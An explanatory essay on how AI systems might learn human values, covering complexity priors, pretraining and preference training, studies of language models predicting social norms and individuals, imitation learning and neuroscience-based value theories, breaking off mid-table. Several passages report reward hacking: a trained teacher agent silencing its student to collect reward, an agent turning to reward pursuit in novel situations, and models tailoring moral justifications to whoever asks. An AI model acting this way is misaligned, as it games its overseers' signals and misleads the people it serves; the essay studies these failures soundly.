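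A system generally has many valid interpretations, and they can be very different. More observation would not narrow them down, because the theorist already knows everything about the system's behaviour. Following the system over time does not help either, because a valid interpretation stays valid if the theorist updates the attributed beliefs by a form of Bayes' rule after any new observation.

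Ben, the shopper who took the anchovies, might want anchovies, or he might want tuna and have misread the can. If his behaviour were fully deterministic, he might also want something else and believe he will never get it if he deviates from his exact route through the shop.

McGregor and colleagues do not think anyone should explain a real agent by this last kind of belief. They present their framework's inability to rank interpretations as a limitation, and suspect that a way to rank them may come from limits on an agent's memory and computing power. Kosoy's measure is one proposal for such a ranking. It gives the contrived reading of Ben a score of about zero, since a description of the belief has to include his whole route. So their result doesn't refute her approach, but it does mean that her approach relies entirely on the complexity penalty to choose between interpretations that fit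 the behaviour equally well.

The penalty is much less decisive between the other two readings, "wants anchovies" and "wants tuna but misread the can", because both are short. A theorem by Armstrong and Mindermann suggests that simplicity does not reliably pick out the correct reading in such pairs, though Kosoy disputes their conclusion.

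## The case for learning values from human data at scale

Most people would settle the question about Ben without measuring complexity. They know that shoppers sometimes pick up the wrong can, and that someone who has done so will probably grumble about it at dinner. The argument for learning values from data is that a machine can acquire this kind of knowledge much as language models acquired grammar, from a very large record of what people write and do. If that works, the learner's assumptions about people will come from data about people, so nobody will have to find a perfect universal formula or write down a psychology by hand.

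Delphi, an early model described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), learned from 1.75 million human moral judgements collected for the purpose, most of them made by educated crowd workers in the United States. Current language models pick up much of this moral knowledge as a by-product of predicting ordinary text. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which researchers identified moral categories from a model's internal activations using a simple linear rule, which suggests that a model can learn such categories without explicit moral supervision.

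### Pretraining as an acquired prior

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to make the correct token more probable. Text about people is easier to predict with some grasp of what they want and believe. If a forum post begins "My sister read my diary", a good predictor gives anger a much higher probability than gratitude. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, note that this training objective is the right one from a Bayesian perspective. They cite Ilya Sutskever's argument that neural networks generalise well because they roughly share Solomonoff's preference for short programs.

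Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text in the manner of a saint or a swindler. A further stage of training selects among these behaviours. In its best-known form, people compare pairs of replies, and a separate model learns from their choices to score replies. The usual formula is the one for noisy rationality, with replies in place of Ben's cans. Reinforcement learning then raises the score, subject to a penalty for straying from the base model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the replies that the trained model gives. Here π(y) is the probability of reply y after training, and π₀(y) is its probability under the base model. If r(y) is the score and λ is the weight of the penalty, the best trade-off is

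π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the scores in the role of evidence.

Suppose someone wants help writing to a friend whose mother has died. The base model gives a 60% chance to a formal condolence, 30% to a warm personal note, and 10% to a warm note that also offers to bring dinner. If their scores are 0, 1 and 2 and λ is 1, training changes the probabilities to 28%, 38% and 34%. A reply with a one-in-a-million chance under the base model would need a score of more than 13 to become as likely as the formal condolence. Training on preference data therefore mostly shifts probability among behaviours that pretraining has already made fairly likely, so the model doesn't have to learn about grief or friendship from the preference data alone.

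Leading laboratories also specify values in writing. Anthropic trains its general-access Claude models on *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), which explains why the models should act in certain ways and keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. In October 2026, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised OpenAI's Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. People at the companies chose these principles, so they were not inferred from observed behaviour. But the documents depend heavily on pretraining, because a word like "care" would specify almost nothing to a machine with no prior knowledge of people.

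### Predicting what people generally think

Some of the best evidence that models have such knowledge concerns everyday manners. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) had 555 Americans rate the appropriateness of actions in different places, such as laughing at a job interview, from 0 to 9. The 555 scenarios paired 37 actions with 15 places, and each received about 40 ratings. The researchers then asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating for every scenario. Its estimates explained 89% of the variance in the averages and were closer to them than any participant's own ratings. Of the models released later in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7% of the participants, GPT-5 beat 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 beat 96.0%.

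The comparison slightly favors the models, because they estimated an average while the participants gave their own opinions. A participant who knew the consensus but disagreed with it would count as inaccurate. The models also tended to share mistakes. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church at 2.7, while people rated it at 6.4, perhaps because people were thinking of prayer books. Still, the models reached this accuracy without anyone giving them a theory of manners.

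Differences between groups are a harder test. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, gave Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 the national result of a survey question and had them predict the answers of a particular group, such as an age band or a region. On 382 group differences larger than sampling noise, the two models got the direction right 82.9% and 80.9% of the time, counting a prediction of no difference as half right. A statistical model based on each group's past departures from the national figure scored 76.8%. Imam's own smaller model scored 84.3%, a statistical tie with the Claude models, after training on more than 12 million published group results from about 40 European countries. (Imam founded the company that develops a commercial product based on it.)

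The general-purpose models predicted answers to newly worded questions more accurately than the specialised one. Between 3.3% and 3.7% of their predicted answers would have to move to another option to match the published results, compared with 4.7% for Imam's model. This modestly supports relying on general learning, although the Claude models' pretraining data may have included some of the published surveys.

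### Predicting particular people

Large-scale work on simulating individuals began with *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewed 1,052 US adults for about two hours each, and the participants also filled in surveys and played economic games for real money. The original version reported that simulations based on the interviews predicted participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own two weeks later. For a 2026 revision, the researchers used Claude Opus 5.5 and withheld the answers it had to predict.

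| Test | Same prediction for everyone | Demographics only | Interview and survey | Participants' own retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey, correct answers | 59.3% | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Personality traits, average error on a scale from 1 to 5 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Economic games, average error on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

On the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family, predictions from a demographic profile were hardly more accurate than assuming that everyone gives the most common answer. Adding the interview and survey raised accuracy to about 92% of the participants' consistency in repeating their own answers. Much of the improvement remained when Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of the interview.

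The results from the games are less encouraging. Participants had to share money, or decide whether to trust or cooperate with another player, and the personal detail did not improve the predictions. The simulated players also stayed closer than real people to the choices that earn the most money. These results may matter more for learning values than the survey results, because people in the games acted on their preferences at some cost to themselves, whereas in the surveys they only described them.

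In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built a "digital twin" of each participant from answers to more than 500 questions. They then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins, measuring 164 outcomes on less familiar topics, such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation. The average correlation between people's answers and their twins' was only 0.20. The twins scored 74.8% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 74.6% for simulations based on demographics, 73.4% for a model with no information about the person, and 62.9% for random answers.

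Part of the gap between these results and Park's probably comes from differences in the questions asked. A person's life story and answers to most of a survey are a good guide to their remaining answers, but perhaps not to their responses in an unfamiliar experiment. The choice of model may matter too. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) also found large errors about individuals, with simulated respondents' answers on immigration and morality overlapping with those of their real counterparts only about 40% of the time.

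### Other cultures, disagreements and motives

A model can predict everyday norms well for the United States but poorly for other societies. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, compared ratings of 150 scenarios by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies with estimates from four models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In all four models' estimates, societies differed less than half as much as they did in the survey. The models were also poor at identifying which societies are stricter about which behaviors. For the average scenario, estimated and measured ratings correlated across societies at between 0.23 and 0.33.

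The models' estimates were better for kissing and flirting than for talking or reading a newspaper, possibly because people write more about cultural differences over behaviour they find vulgar. Prompts in local languages helped modestly, but no model recovered the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia in either English or Arabic. When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States. Eriksson and colleagues could not tell whether the models lack the knowledge or the prompts failed to bring it out. More data would help if the knowledge is missing, but otherwise the prompts need better questions.

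Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, found a similar reliance on national stereotypes in simulations of the European Social Survey, though the study tested only two small, older models. Adding the country's name to a basic profile raised the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages from about zero to 0.52. Adding further details about the respondent brought no consistent improvement. Averaging the neighbouring countries' real results gave a closer estimate of a country's real results than any of the simulations did.

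People also disagree within a culture. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,618 dilemmas from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and compares the share of commenters who found the behaviour acceptable with the share of a model's answers that did. The shares were close when nearly all the commenters agreed. On the most divisive dilemmas, GPT models' shares differed from the commenters' by an average of 34 percentage points. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of the values they mentioned in their reasons, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common values. Adding to the prompts sampled sets of the values that people bring up in similar cases improved agreement with the human judgements by 64.3%.

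A model's average judgment can also match people's for the wrong reasons. In Wu and Dreher (2026), *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, two groups of people and five models judged a doctor who either kept quiet about fraudulent billing or reported it. Both people and models generally rated the doctor's character higher for reporting the fraud. But in the main comparison, people did not see the doctor who reported it as keener to help others, and they were somewhat more likely to suspect a wish to harm a colleague. Every model rated that doctor as more helpful, by between 0.65 and 3.52 points on a six-point scale. Anyone who used these models to learn why people approve of whistleblowers would get the wrong answer, even though the models predicted the approval. Steinhardt and Evans's example of the person who spends 99 days on boring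 work shows the same problem.

### Knowing what people value and acting on it

The main objection to this approach is that a system can predict what people value perfectly and still not act on it, just as a fraudster can study what his victims care about and still cheat them. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* cites one study in which models' judgements of particular cases were inconsistent with their own abstract principles, and another in which models changed their moral justifications to suit who seemed to be asking.

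Defenders of learning from data can accept the distinction, because they expect pretraining to supply only the knowledge, and preference data or written principles to supply the aim. The knowledge makes the aim much easier to specify. A limited number of comparisons or a few pages of principles could not define good behaviour for a model that knew nothing, but they might be enough to pick out a concept that a pretrained model already has.

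This reply works only if the training picks out the right concept. Raters can reward only what looks good to them. A model that aims to give good answers and one that aims to give answers raters like will behave the same wherever the raters judge correctly, so comparisons from those cases cannot distinguish the two.

### Imitating people without inferring their values

Another response is to close the gap between knowing and acting by having the machine do whatever it predicts a person would do. Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, extends Solomonoff induction to such an agent, which needs no reward function. The agent's hypotheses are programs that each generate both its actions and the world's responses.

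An agent might be given a long transcript of complaints and a clerk's replies. On some turns the clerk's real reply appears, and on others the agent writes one by sampling from its prediction of what the clerk would have written. The agent updates its beliefs only on the complaints and the clerk's real replies. If it also updated on its own replies and happened to sample a rude one, it would treat that reply as evidence that the clerk is rude, and would become more likely to write rude replies.

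Suppose that a coin toss decides who writes each reply, independently of what the clerk would say, and that the agent chooses its words without knowing how the coin has landed. Ortega proves that the total expected KL divergence between the clerk's replies and the agent's, over all time, is at most

r × ln(1/w),

where w is the prior weight of the program that generates the clerk and the rest of the transcript, and r is the highest odds, on any turn, that the agent has to write. If the clerk would always give one definite reply, this number also limits how many wrong replies the agent can be expected to make. With a fair coin and a program of 1,000 bits, the limit is 693. If the agent writes nine replies in ten, r is 9 and the limit rises to about 6,240.

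The agent never has to separate the clerk's values from the clerk's mistakes, but it copies both. It is also as uncomputable as Solomonoff induction. Ortega says the theorem is not a safety guarantee, because it limits how far the agent departs from its model, not the consequences. The coin toss also matters, because if a manager released only the polite replies, the agent could predict those perfectly and still be wrong about what the clerk would write on the other turns. Real records of human behaviour are rarely a random selection.

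*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) also describes agents that use a Solomonoff prior to predict their own actions along with their observations. These agents do treat their own actions as evidence, particularly about other agents that resemble them. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. One of these agents would cooperate with an exact copy of itself, because its choice indicates what the copy will choose. The agents plan for reward and don't imitate people, so someone would still have to give them suitable goals.

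A faithful imitator of people would also have roughly human abilities. Developers who want more than that can train an agent for reward and use a KL penalty to keep its behaviour close to the imitator's. Cohen and colleagues show that this constrains the agent less than one would expect when the imitator is an ideal Bayesian predictor. Such a predictor gives simpler programs more prior probability, and its data doesn't settle how people would behave in an unprecedented situation. A program that behaves as people do until something unprecedented happens, and then pursues reward, is only slightly longer than one that behaves as people do throughout. The predictor therefore gives the first program some probability, even if no person would ever act that way, and an agent trained for reward can adopt that program's behaviour while incurring only a small KL penalty. More data about people reduces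 this problem extremely slowly, because simple new events keep occurring.

The researchers also ran a small experiment in which the language model Mixtral played a student and an agent built on the same model played a teacher. The teacher earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. They capped the teacher's KL divergence from the base model at 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation. Ten nats is enough for the agent to always do something the base model would do once in 22,000 tries. The teacher learned to say little or nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the untrained teacher above the one with the 20-nat limit 88.7% of the time. The experiment shows an agent exploiting a simple behaviour that remained possible under its base model, but it does not test whether pursuing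 reward is simple in the way the theorem requires.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis assigns to it, and uses the remaining probability to ask a person for help. With high probability, staying close to this imitator constrains an agent at least as tightly as staying close to the real person would. The imitator asks for help less often over time. However, the ideal version requires too much computation to run, and in 2024 the researchers did not know how to build a practical approximation.

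## The case that a science of human values is needed regardless

Kosoy would have the machine work out human psychology, and those who favour learning from data expect a system to learn it from text. Other researchers think people will have to do much of this work themselves. Their strongest claim is that a data-driven science of people would be necessary even if someone found a fast substitute for Solomonoff induction.

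Sarma and Hay argue in *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) that a machine that learns values by watching people has to begin with some rough assumptions about those values. With better assumptions, the machine could learn from fewer examples and would therefore do less harm while learning, according to *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (Sarma, Hay and Safron, 2017). *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (Sarma, Safron and Hay, 2018) adds that better assumptions might also make some now-intractable safety methods practical.

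These benefits would make the science useful, but the case that it is necessary rests on another claim, that something outside the method has to determine what counts as a value.

### Fewer examples, fewer accidents, less searching

An observer who starts with better prior knowledge needs fewer observations to learn what Ben the shopper values. Suppose Ben prefers anchovies, but an ill-informed observer starts at a million to one against this. If Ben follows the formula for noisy rationality, with the same numbers as before, each purchase either multiplies or divides the odds by 7.39. On average, a purchase moves the natural logarithm of the odds about 1.52 towards the truth, so the observer needs about nine purchases to reach even odds. An observer who had studied other shoppers and started at only a hundred to one against would need about three.

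Making the starting odds 10,000 times better has reduced the number of purchases needed by six. That hardly matters for groceries, but few people choose a career or a dying parent's treatment nine times. Prior knowledge helps most with values that people seldom act on, which probably include some of those they care about most.

How the learner represents the world may also matter. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* reports that AI systems whose internal representations resemble people's are better able to learn an individual's values quickly and without causing harm while learning.

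If a machine acts while it learns, needing fewer examples may mean causing fewer accidents. Sarma and Hay borrow a case from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a household robot cooks the family's cat because it has learned that meat is nutritious but not what a pet means to its owners. The robot would learn a great deal from the family's reaction, but the cat would already be dead. A robot that started with the assumption that people form attachments to animals wouldn't need that lesson. The argument is weaker for a machine that watches before it acts, as Kosoy's would, or one that asks for help when it is unsure, like the cautious imitator that Cohen and colleagues propose.

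Prior knowledge can also shrink the search. A computer that tested a billion hypotheses a second would need about 37 years to test every 60-bit string. If research on people fixed 30 of the bits, the computer could test the remaining possibilities in about a second. Practical methods search more efficiently, but they also usually run faster with fewer hypotheses.

This saving in computation doesn't show that the science is needed regardless, because a tractable universal method would make the saving unnecessary. The saving in examples also matters less as data accumulate. Someone with Kosoy's hopes could accept all of these benefits and still regard a science of people as a stopgap.

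### Deciding what counts as a value

Unlimited data and computing power would not remove the remaining difficulty. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano imagines having both, including a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. He argues that building ever more accurate models of people does not show how to separate the good part of their decisions from the bad part. In *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong prove a theorem that formalizes a closely related worry.

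An early discussion of this problem in terms of Solomonoff induction appears in the comments on a blog post by the AI safety researcher Kaj Sotala. One commenter imagined giving perfect data about human minds to an engine that searches all possible models, as Solomonoff induction does. The only built-in structure would be a few lines of mathematics describing an agent that pursues reward, and whatever reward function the engine filled in would be the person's values. Christiano replied that the best predictive model need not use the reward function this way. It could describe the whole person elsewhere and put something useless in the reward function's place.

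The commenter then wrote out the equations for such an agent, in which the value of taking action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = Σ p(s, a, s′) [R(s′) + g V(s′)].

The sum is over the possible next states s′. Their probabilities, p, come from the agent's model of the world. R is the reward, V is the value of what comes later, and g is the discount applied to V. The commenter saw that because the probabilities multiply the rewards, a change in one could replace a change in the other. The search might return a reward of 1 everywhere and put everything of interest in the model of the world.

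The commenter proposed to fix this by adding facts about the brain. The size of the cortex, which does much of the brain's modelling of the world, could be used to limit the complexity of p. The engine could also learn p separately, from situations in which people watch but do not act. Later versions would probably need increasingly detailed models of the brain. The commenter had started with almost no assumptions about people, but now needed some from neuroscience, even in a thought experiment with unlimited computing power.

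It is less clear that science can supply everything that is missing. Neuroscience might show that one process produces a craving and another produces the regret that follows, but not which of them a machine should serve. In another online discussion, a critic told Sotala that defining human values is a job for moral philosophy, because what people believe doesn't tell us much about what is good. Sotala answered that philosophers had spent some 2,500 years looking for explicit principles without agreeing on any. He thought people probably judge right and wrong using statistical models too complicated to write down, just as they can recognise a man without being able to define one. He thought psychologists would have to find out what those models are like.

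That seems right, but someone would still have to decide whose judgements the machine should use, and what frame of mind those people should be in when they make them. The most defensible version of the claim is probably that a science of people has to supply much of the content of the outside assumptions but cannot justify them by itself.

### Values that mammals share

As a starting point, Sarma and Hay divide human values into those that all mammals share, the contribution of human cognition, and the results of several thousand years of social and cultural history. For the mammalian part, they rely on affective neuroscience, the study of how brains produce emotion, and especially on the work of Jaak Panksepp. He traced the basic emotions to circuits below the cortex, which differ less among mammals than the cortex does. He listed seven systems: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or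 grief, and play. Seeking, for example, drives an animal to explore and pursue rewards, while panic or grief makes a young animal cry when it loses its mother.

On this view, much of the variety in human values comes from thought and history building on a small common base. If one friend wants Indian food for the spice and another wants Italian for the noodles, Thai food will suit them both. Sarma and Hay raise the possibility that many conflicts between cultures are like this, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would see solutions that people miss. Choosing a dinner is very different from settling a conflict between two peoples who hold the same hill sacred. Still, a machine that started from a few basic drives would have much less to learn, and could fill in the rest from literature, film and news.

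Sarma and Hay leave it unclear whether the machine would use these systems to interpret people or have them as its own drives. They describe a rough initial picture of human values that observation would refine, but also an AI built around "a core mammalian goal structure". The difference matters because one of the systems is rage. A machine could use knowledge of rage to understand a quarrel, but it could start one if rage were among its own drives. Sarma and Hay acknowledge that they have set anger, aggression and violence aside.

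Sarma and colleagues later gave a second version with a separate category for specifically human elaborations of the mammalian systems, such as belonging to a family or group, telling stories and giving gifts.

*Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) argues that human values form mainly in a person's verbal model of the world, and that culture and experience do the most to organise that model. In this account, the brain's reward circuits help to mark some concepts as good and others as bad. If this is right, a machine may learn more about values from what people write than from recordings of the midbrain.

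### Values as concepts with feelings attached

In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) proposes a definition of human values based on how the brain works. He begins with an example of what a record of choices leaves out. In one experiment, children can point to a tray with five treats or a tray with two, knowing that they will get the treats on the other tray. Three-year-olds often point to the tray with five. A utility function fitted to these choices would imply that they prefer fewer treats.

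A list of preferences also leaves out the reasons for them. American law once gave landowners control of everything above their land, to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Sotala suggests that the change seemed acceptable because it took little from landowners and made air travel possible. A machine given only the fact that people thought ownership should extend upwards indefinitely could not have inferred that they would accept the change.

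Sotala's own definition relies on the distinction between an immediate reward and the value of a state, which includes future rewards. He argues that evolution shaped people to find certain things rewarding because those things had helped their ancestors reproduce. People then form concepts that group situations with similar prospects of reward, and come to value those concepts for their own sake. Sotala defines human values as these concepts, and suggests that the brain records how valuable they are at least partly through affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling that accompanies a thought.

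Several findings fit this picture, though they don't rule out other definitions. Someone assaulted on a particular street may come to fear even the thought of walking there, much as a learning algorithm passes a low value back from a bad state to the states that lead to it. Rats normally dislike an intensely salty taste, but when deprived of salt they begin to want it even before tasting it again, as one would expect if the brain recalculates value to suit the body's needs. An AI agent DeepMind trained to play Space Invaders represented screens similarly when they had similar values, even if they looked different.

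The definition gives researchers something to study besides behaviour, but they must still decide what counts as a value. Wanting and liking depend on separate processes in the brain, and an intervention can suppress one without affecting the other. Sotala concentrates on liking because wanting something without liking it seems to him closer to a compulsion. He calls this a preliminary conjecture and bases it on intuition. But a parent who gets up at three in the morning for a crying baby may want to do so without liking any of it, and most parents would not call that a compulsion. Sotala's choice is a normative assumption that brain scans could not have settled.

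Brain data could also be used directly in the learning process. In the blog post mentioned above, Sotala describes a 2011 experiment in which people in a scanner saw the names of tools and dwellings and, separately, drawings of them. The researchers trained a classifier on the brain activity that the words evoked in all but one of the participants, then tested it on the remaining person's response to the drawings. It could reliably tell tools from dwellings for 8 of the 12 people. Sotala suggests training an AI so that a classifier built from human brain activity would also recognise the AI's concepts. Tools and dwellings are much simpler concepts than fairness or loyalty, and the method may not extend to them.

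### Working out one value from another

No science could measure what people think about every possible outcome. De Font-Reaulx argues that it wouldn't have to, because people hold many of their values for the sake of other values. For example, he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he doesn't know, would not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because the cousin presumably values good health.

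His formula for the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x),

where r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake and the sum runs over the other outcomes x that o might affect. In the simplest version, the impact is the difference that o makes to the person's expected value from x, according to the person's own beliefs.

His example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she doesn't want the flu. Suppose she rates having the flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%. Her expected loss falls from 10 to 4, so the vaccination is worth 6 to her, or 5 if she dislikes the needle enough to subtract 1. If she learned she was already immune, it would be worth −1.

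A standard inverse reinforcement learner might conclude from her visit to the clinic that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. It would then expect her to want the vaccine even if she were immune, and would have learned nothing about her attitude to flu. De Font-Reaulx accepts that statistical prediction works in some areas, such as Spotify's recommendations of unfamiliar bands. He doubts that it can cope with highly personal circumstances, and thinks it must fail for unprecedented catastrophes, because there are no earlier cases to generalise from. (A language model might do better than he allows, since it may have learned from text how people reason about one thing for the sake of another.)

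If de Font-Reaulx is right, researchers have far fewer values to discover, but they still need the basic ones and the beliefs that connect them to everything else. He cites a large body of neuroscience to support the idea that brains calculate expected value. He doesn't list the basic values, and he says the evidence counts against the simplest candidate, pleasure and pain. He also doesn't settle what a machine should do for someone who values smoking only because they falsely believe it is nearly harmless.

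### Learning how to ask

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, made a more practical case in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). If developers teach machines about values by asking people questions, the results will depend on how well people answer, and people have limited knowledge and biased reasoning. Their main example was debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which has the better case. The method works only if honest arguments tend to win, which depends on the human judges as well as the machines.

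Language models in 2019 were too weak to test this realistically, so Irving and Askell proposed using people in their place, with two human debaters trying to convince a human judge. Social scientists are more likely than machine-learning researchers to have the skills to design such experiments well.

This argument doesn't depend on a theory of the brain, and it applies to any learning algorithm that relies on people's answers, so it is probably the most robust argument for studying people whatever happens in machine learning. It is weaker against a method like Kosoy's, which would infer values mainly by observation, although her plan would also need some way to find out whether people were happy with the result.

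### How far anyone can rely on the science

Engineers sometimes ask cognitive scientists for the latest model of human behaviour to plug into a control system. Some scientists who get these requests say they have to reply that no such model exists, and even the basic categories are in dispute.

Panksepp's evidence came largely from experiments on animals. Electrical stimulation of particular sites below the cortex produces organised emotional behaviour, such as attack or flight, and animals will work to turn some kinds of stimulation on and others off. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett rejects the conclusion that the brain has a dedicated circuit for each basic emotion. In her theory of constructed emotion, the brain makes each instance of anger or fear from more general ingredients, including sensations from the body, past experience and concepts learned from other people. She points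 out that researchers have not found a consistent pattern of bodily or brain activity for each emotion. A rat facing a threat may freeze, run or fight, and these responses depend on different circuits, so in her view the word "fear" covers several different things.

The dispute matters for a machine's starting assumptions. The machine could look for the same seven systems in everyone if Panksepp is right. But if Barrett is right, emotions vary more with culture, and a machine that assumed the seven systems might interpret everyone's behaviour using one culture's concepts.

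Many individual findings are also unreliable. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, published the results of repeating 100 studies from leading journals. The original studies reported statistically significant results 97% of the time, but the replications did so only 36% of the time, and their effects were on average about half as large. About half of the findings in cognitive psychology were significant again when repeated, but only a quarter of those in social psychology, which is closer to the study of values.

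A learner can limit the damage from some of these errors by dividing its starting weight in two. It distributes half among hypotheses according to the scientific findings and the other half according to a universal prior. If the findings are wrong, the true hypothesis still has at least half the weight it would have had under the universal prior alone. This sets the learner back by at most one bit of evidence, which Ben's observer could make up in less than half a purchase on average. So even doubtful findings can be worth using to reduce the number of examples needed.

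With this insurance, the science narrows the search less, because the machine also has to consider the hypotheses that the science would have excluded. The insurance also can't correct assumptions about what counts as a value. None of Ben's purchases could show that Sotala was wrong to put liking before wanting, so the designers' initial weights on those two views would never change.

### The replication project and later work

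Sarma and colleagues proposed that researchers first deal with the problem of unreliable findings. They wanted to identify "linchpin" results in the neuroscience of human values, whose confirmation would considerably raise confidence in a whole body of work, and to repeat the studies behind them. They modelled this on the Center for Open Science's replication projects in psychology and cancer biology. They recognised that replication could not settle every disagreement between theories, and suggested workshops and special journal issues for the most important controversies.

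By the time of their 2018 paper, Sarma and colleagues had set up a page on the Open Science Framework, a website for sharing research, to collect suggestions for studies to repeat. They hoped to choose among these using the Delphi method, in which experts answer several rounds of questions and can revise their views between rounds. The project does not seem to have published any replications.

Interest in the underlying idea has continued. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* divides modern AI into architectures, learning rules and training signals, and argues that researchers have largely mastered the first two. It suggests that they may still have something to learn from the brain, most obviously about training signals. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* likewise makes designing reward functions a research priority, along with reverse-engineering human social instincts.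 Like Sarma and Hay's work, both are research programmes more than bodies of results.

Much of the new data has come from research on language models. The systematic record that a science of people would need includes Park and colleagues' interviews, which they used for new tests in 2026, and the ratings of everyday behaviour that Eriksson and colleagues used the same year. Those ratings revealed an error about cultural differences that language models still made after training on enormous amounts of text.

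## Computable approximations of Solomonoff induction and what each gives up

The need for a science of people depends partly on whether a fast substitute for Solomonoff induction is possible. For any computable substitute, a program like the one in Leike and Hutter's proof can always print the bit to which the substitute assigns the lower probability. Solomonoff induction would learn to predict that program after a limited number of errors, but the substitute would keep making errors forever. Any practical method will therefore fail on some sequences, and the designer's choice of which ones matters a great deal if they include records of human behaviour.

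### Sharing time among programs

A computer that tried programs one after another would get stuck on the first one that never finishes. Levin search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973, avoids this by running programs side by side and giving each a share of the time proportional to 2^(−length). *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) describes a version that works in phases. In phase i, every program of k ≤ i bits runs from the beginning for 2^(i−k) steps.

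The table shows the steps given to three programs on an invented machine. The 3-bit program never finishes. The other two print the right answer, one after 1,000 steps and the other after 60.

| Phase | 3 bits, never finishes | 5 bits, needs 1,000 steps | 8 bits, needs 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 32 | 8 | 1 |
| 11 | 256 | 64 | 8 |
| 14 | 2,048 | 512 | 64 (finishes) |
| 15 | 4,096 | 1,024 (finishes) | 128 |

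The 8-bit program finishes first, although it is longer. In general, a k-bit program that needs t steps finishes in the first phase whose number is at least k + log₂ t. If the machine treats every string of bits as a program, the search takes 425,986 steps over 14 phases to find a program that runs for 60 steps.

If a k-bit program finds the answer in t steps, Levin search finds an answer in roughly 2^k × t steps, apart from a small extra factor. The factor 2^k stays the same however large the problem becomes, so in theory the search scales nearly as well as the best program anyone could write. In practice, 2^k is too large for all but the shortest programs, since at 100 bits it is about 10^30. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (2004) shortens the search by reusing programs that solved earlier problems.

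Levin search also needs a test that recognises the right answer. A computer can easily check whether a program prints Ben's shopping record, but there is no comparable test of whether a program correctly states what Ben wants. Levin search stops at the first explanation that passes, whereas Solomonoff induction keeps a weighted mixture of explanations.

### Speed priors

Schmidhuber's 2002 speed prior turns the same trade-off between length and time into probabilities. Solomonoff induction gives a k-bit program a weight of 2^(−k), however long it takes to print the data. Schmidhuber's prior gives it a weight of about 2^(−2k)/t if it takes t steps. Filan and colleagues propose a variant with a weight of 2^(−k)/t, which has the same length penalty as Solomonoff induction.

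If the 5-bit and 8-bit programs in the table both fit some data, Solomonoff induction gives the shorter one 8 times as much weight as the longer one, and Schmidhuber's prior gives it 4 times as much. The variant gives the faster one about twice as much weight as the slower one.

The penalty on time adds little to the bound on errors. If a k-bit program prints the first n bits in t steps, the variant gives those bits a probability of at least 2^(−k)/t. By the argument that limits Solomonoff induction's errors, the total shortfall from certainty is then at most k ln 2 + ln t. For a 1,000-bit program that takes n² steps, this bound is about 693 + 28 after a million bits, and the second term grows only with the logarithm of n.

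The variant also works for random sources, as long as a computer can at least approximate the source's probabilities in polynomial time. Its expected loss after n bits exceeds that of a predictor that knows the true probabilities by at most 2D + 2√(LD), where L is the informed predictor's loss and D grows with the logarithm of n. If D were 20 and the informed predictor made 1,000 errors, the variant would make at most about 323 more.

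Running time is the problem, as the following results show.

| | Schmidhuber's prior | Variant of Filan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
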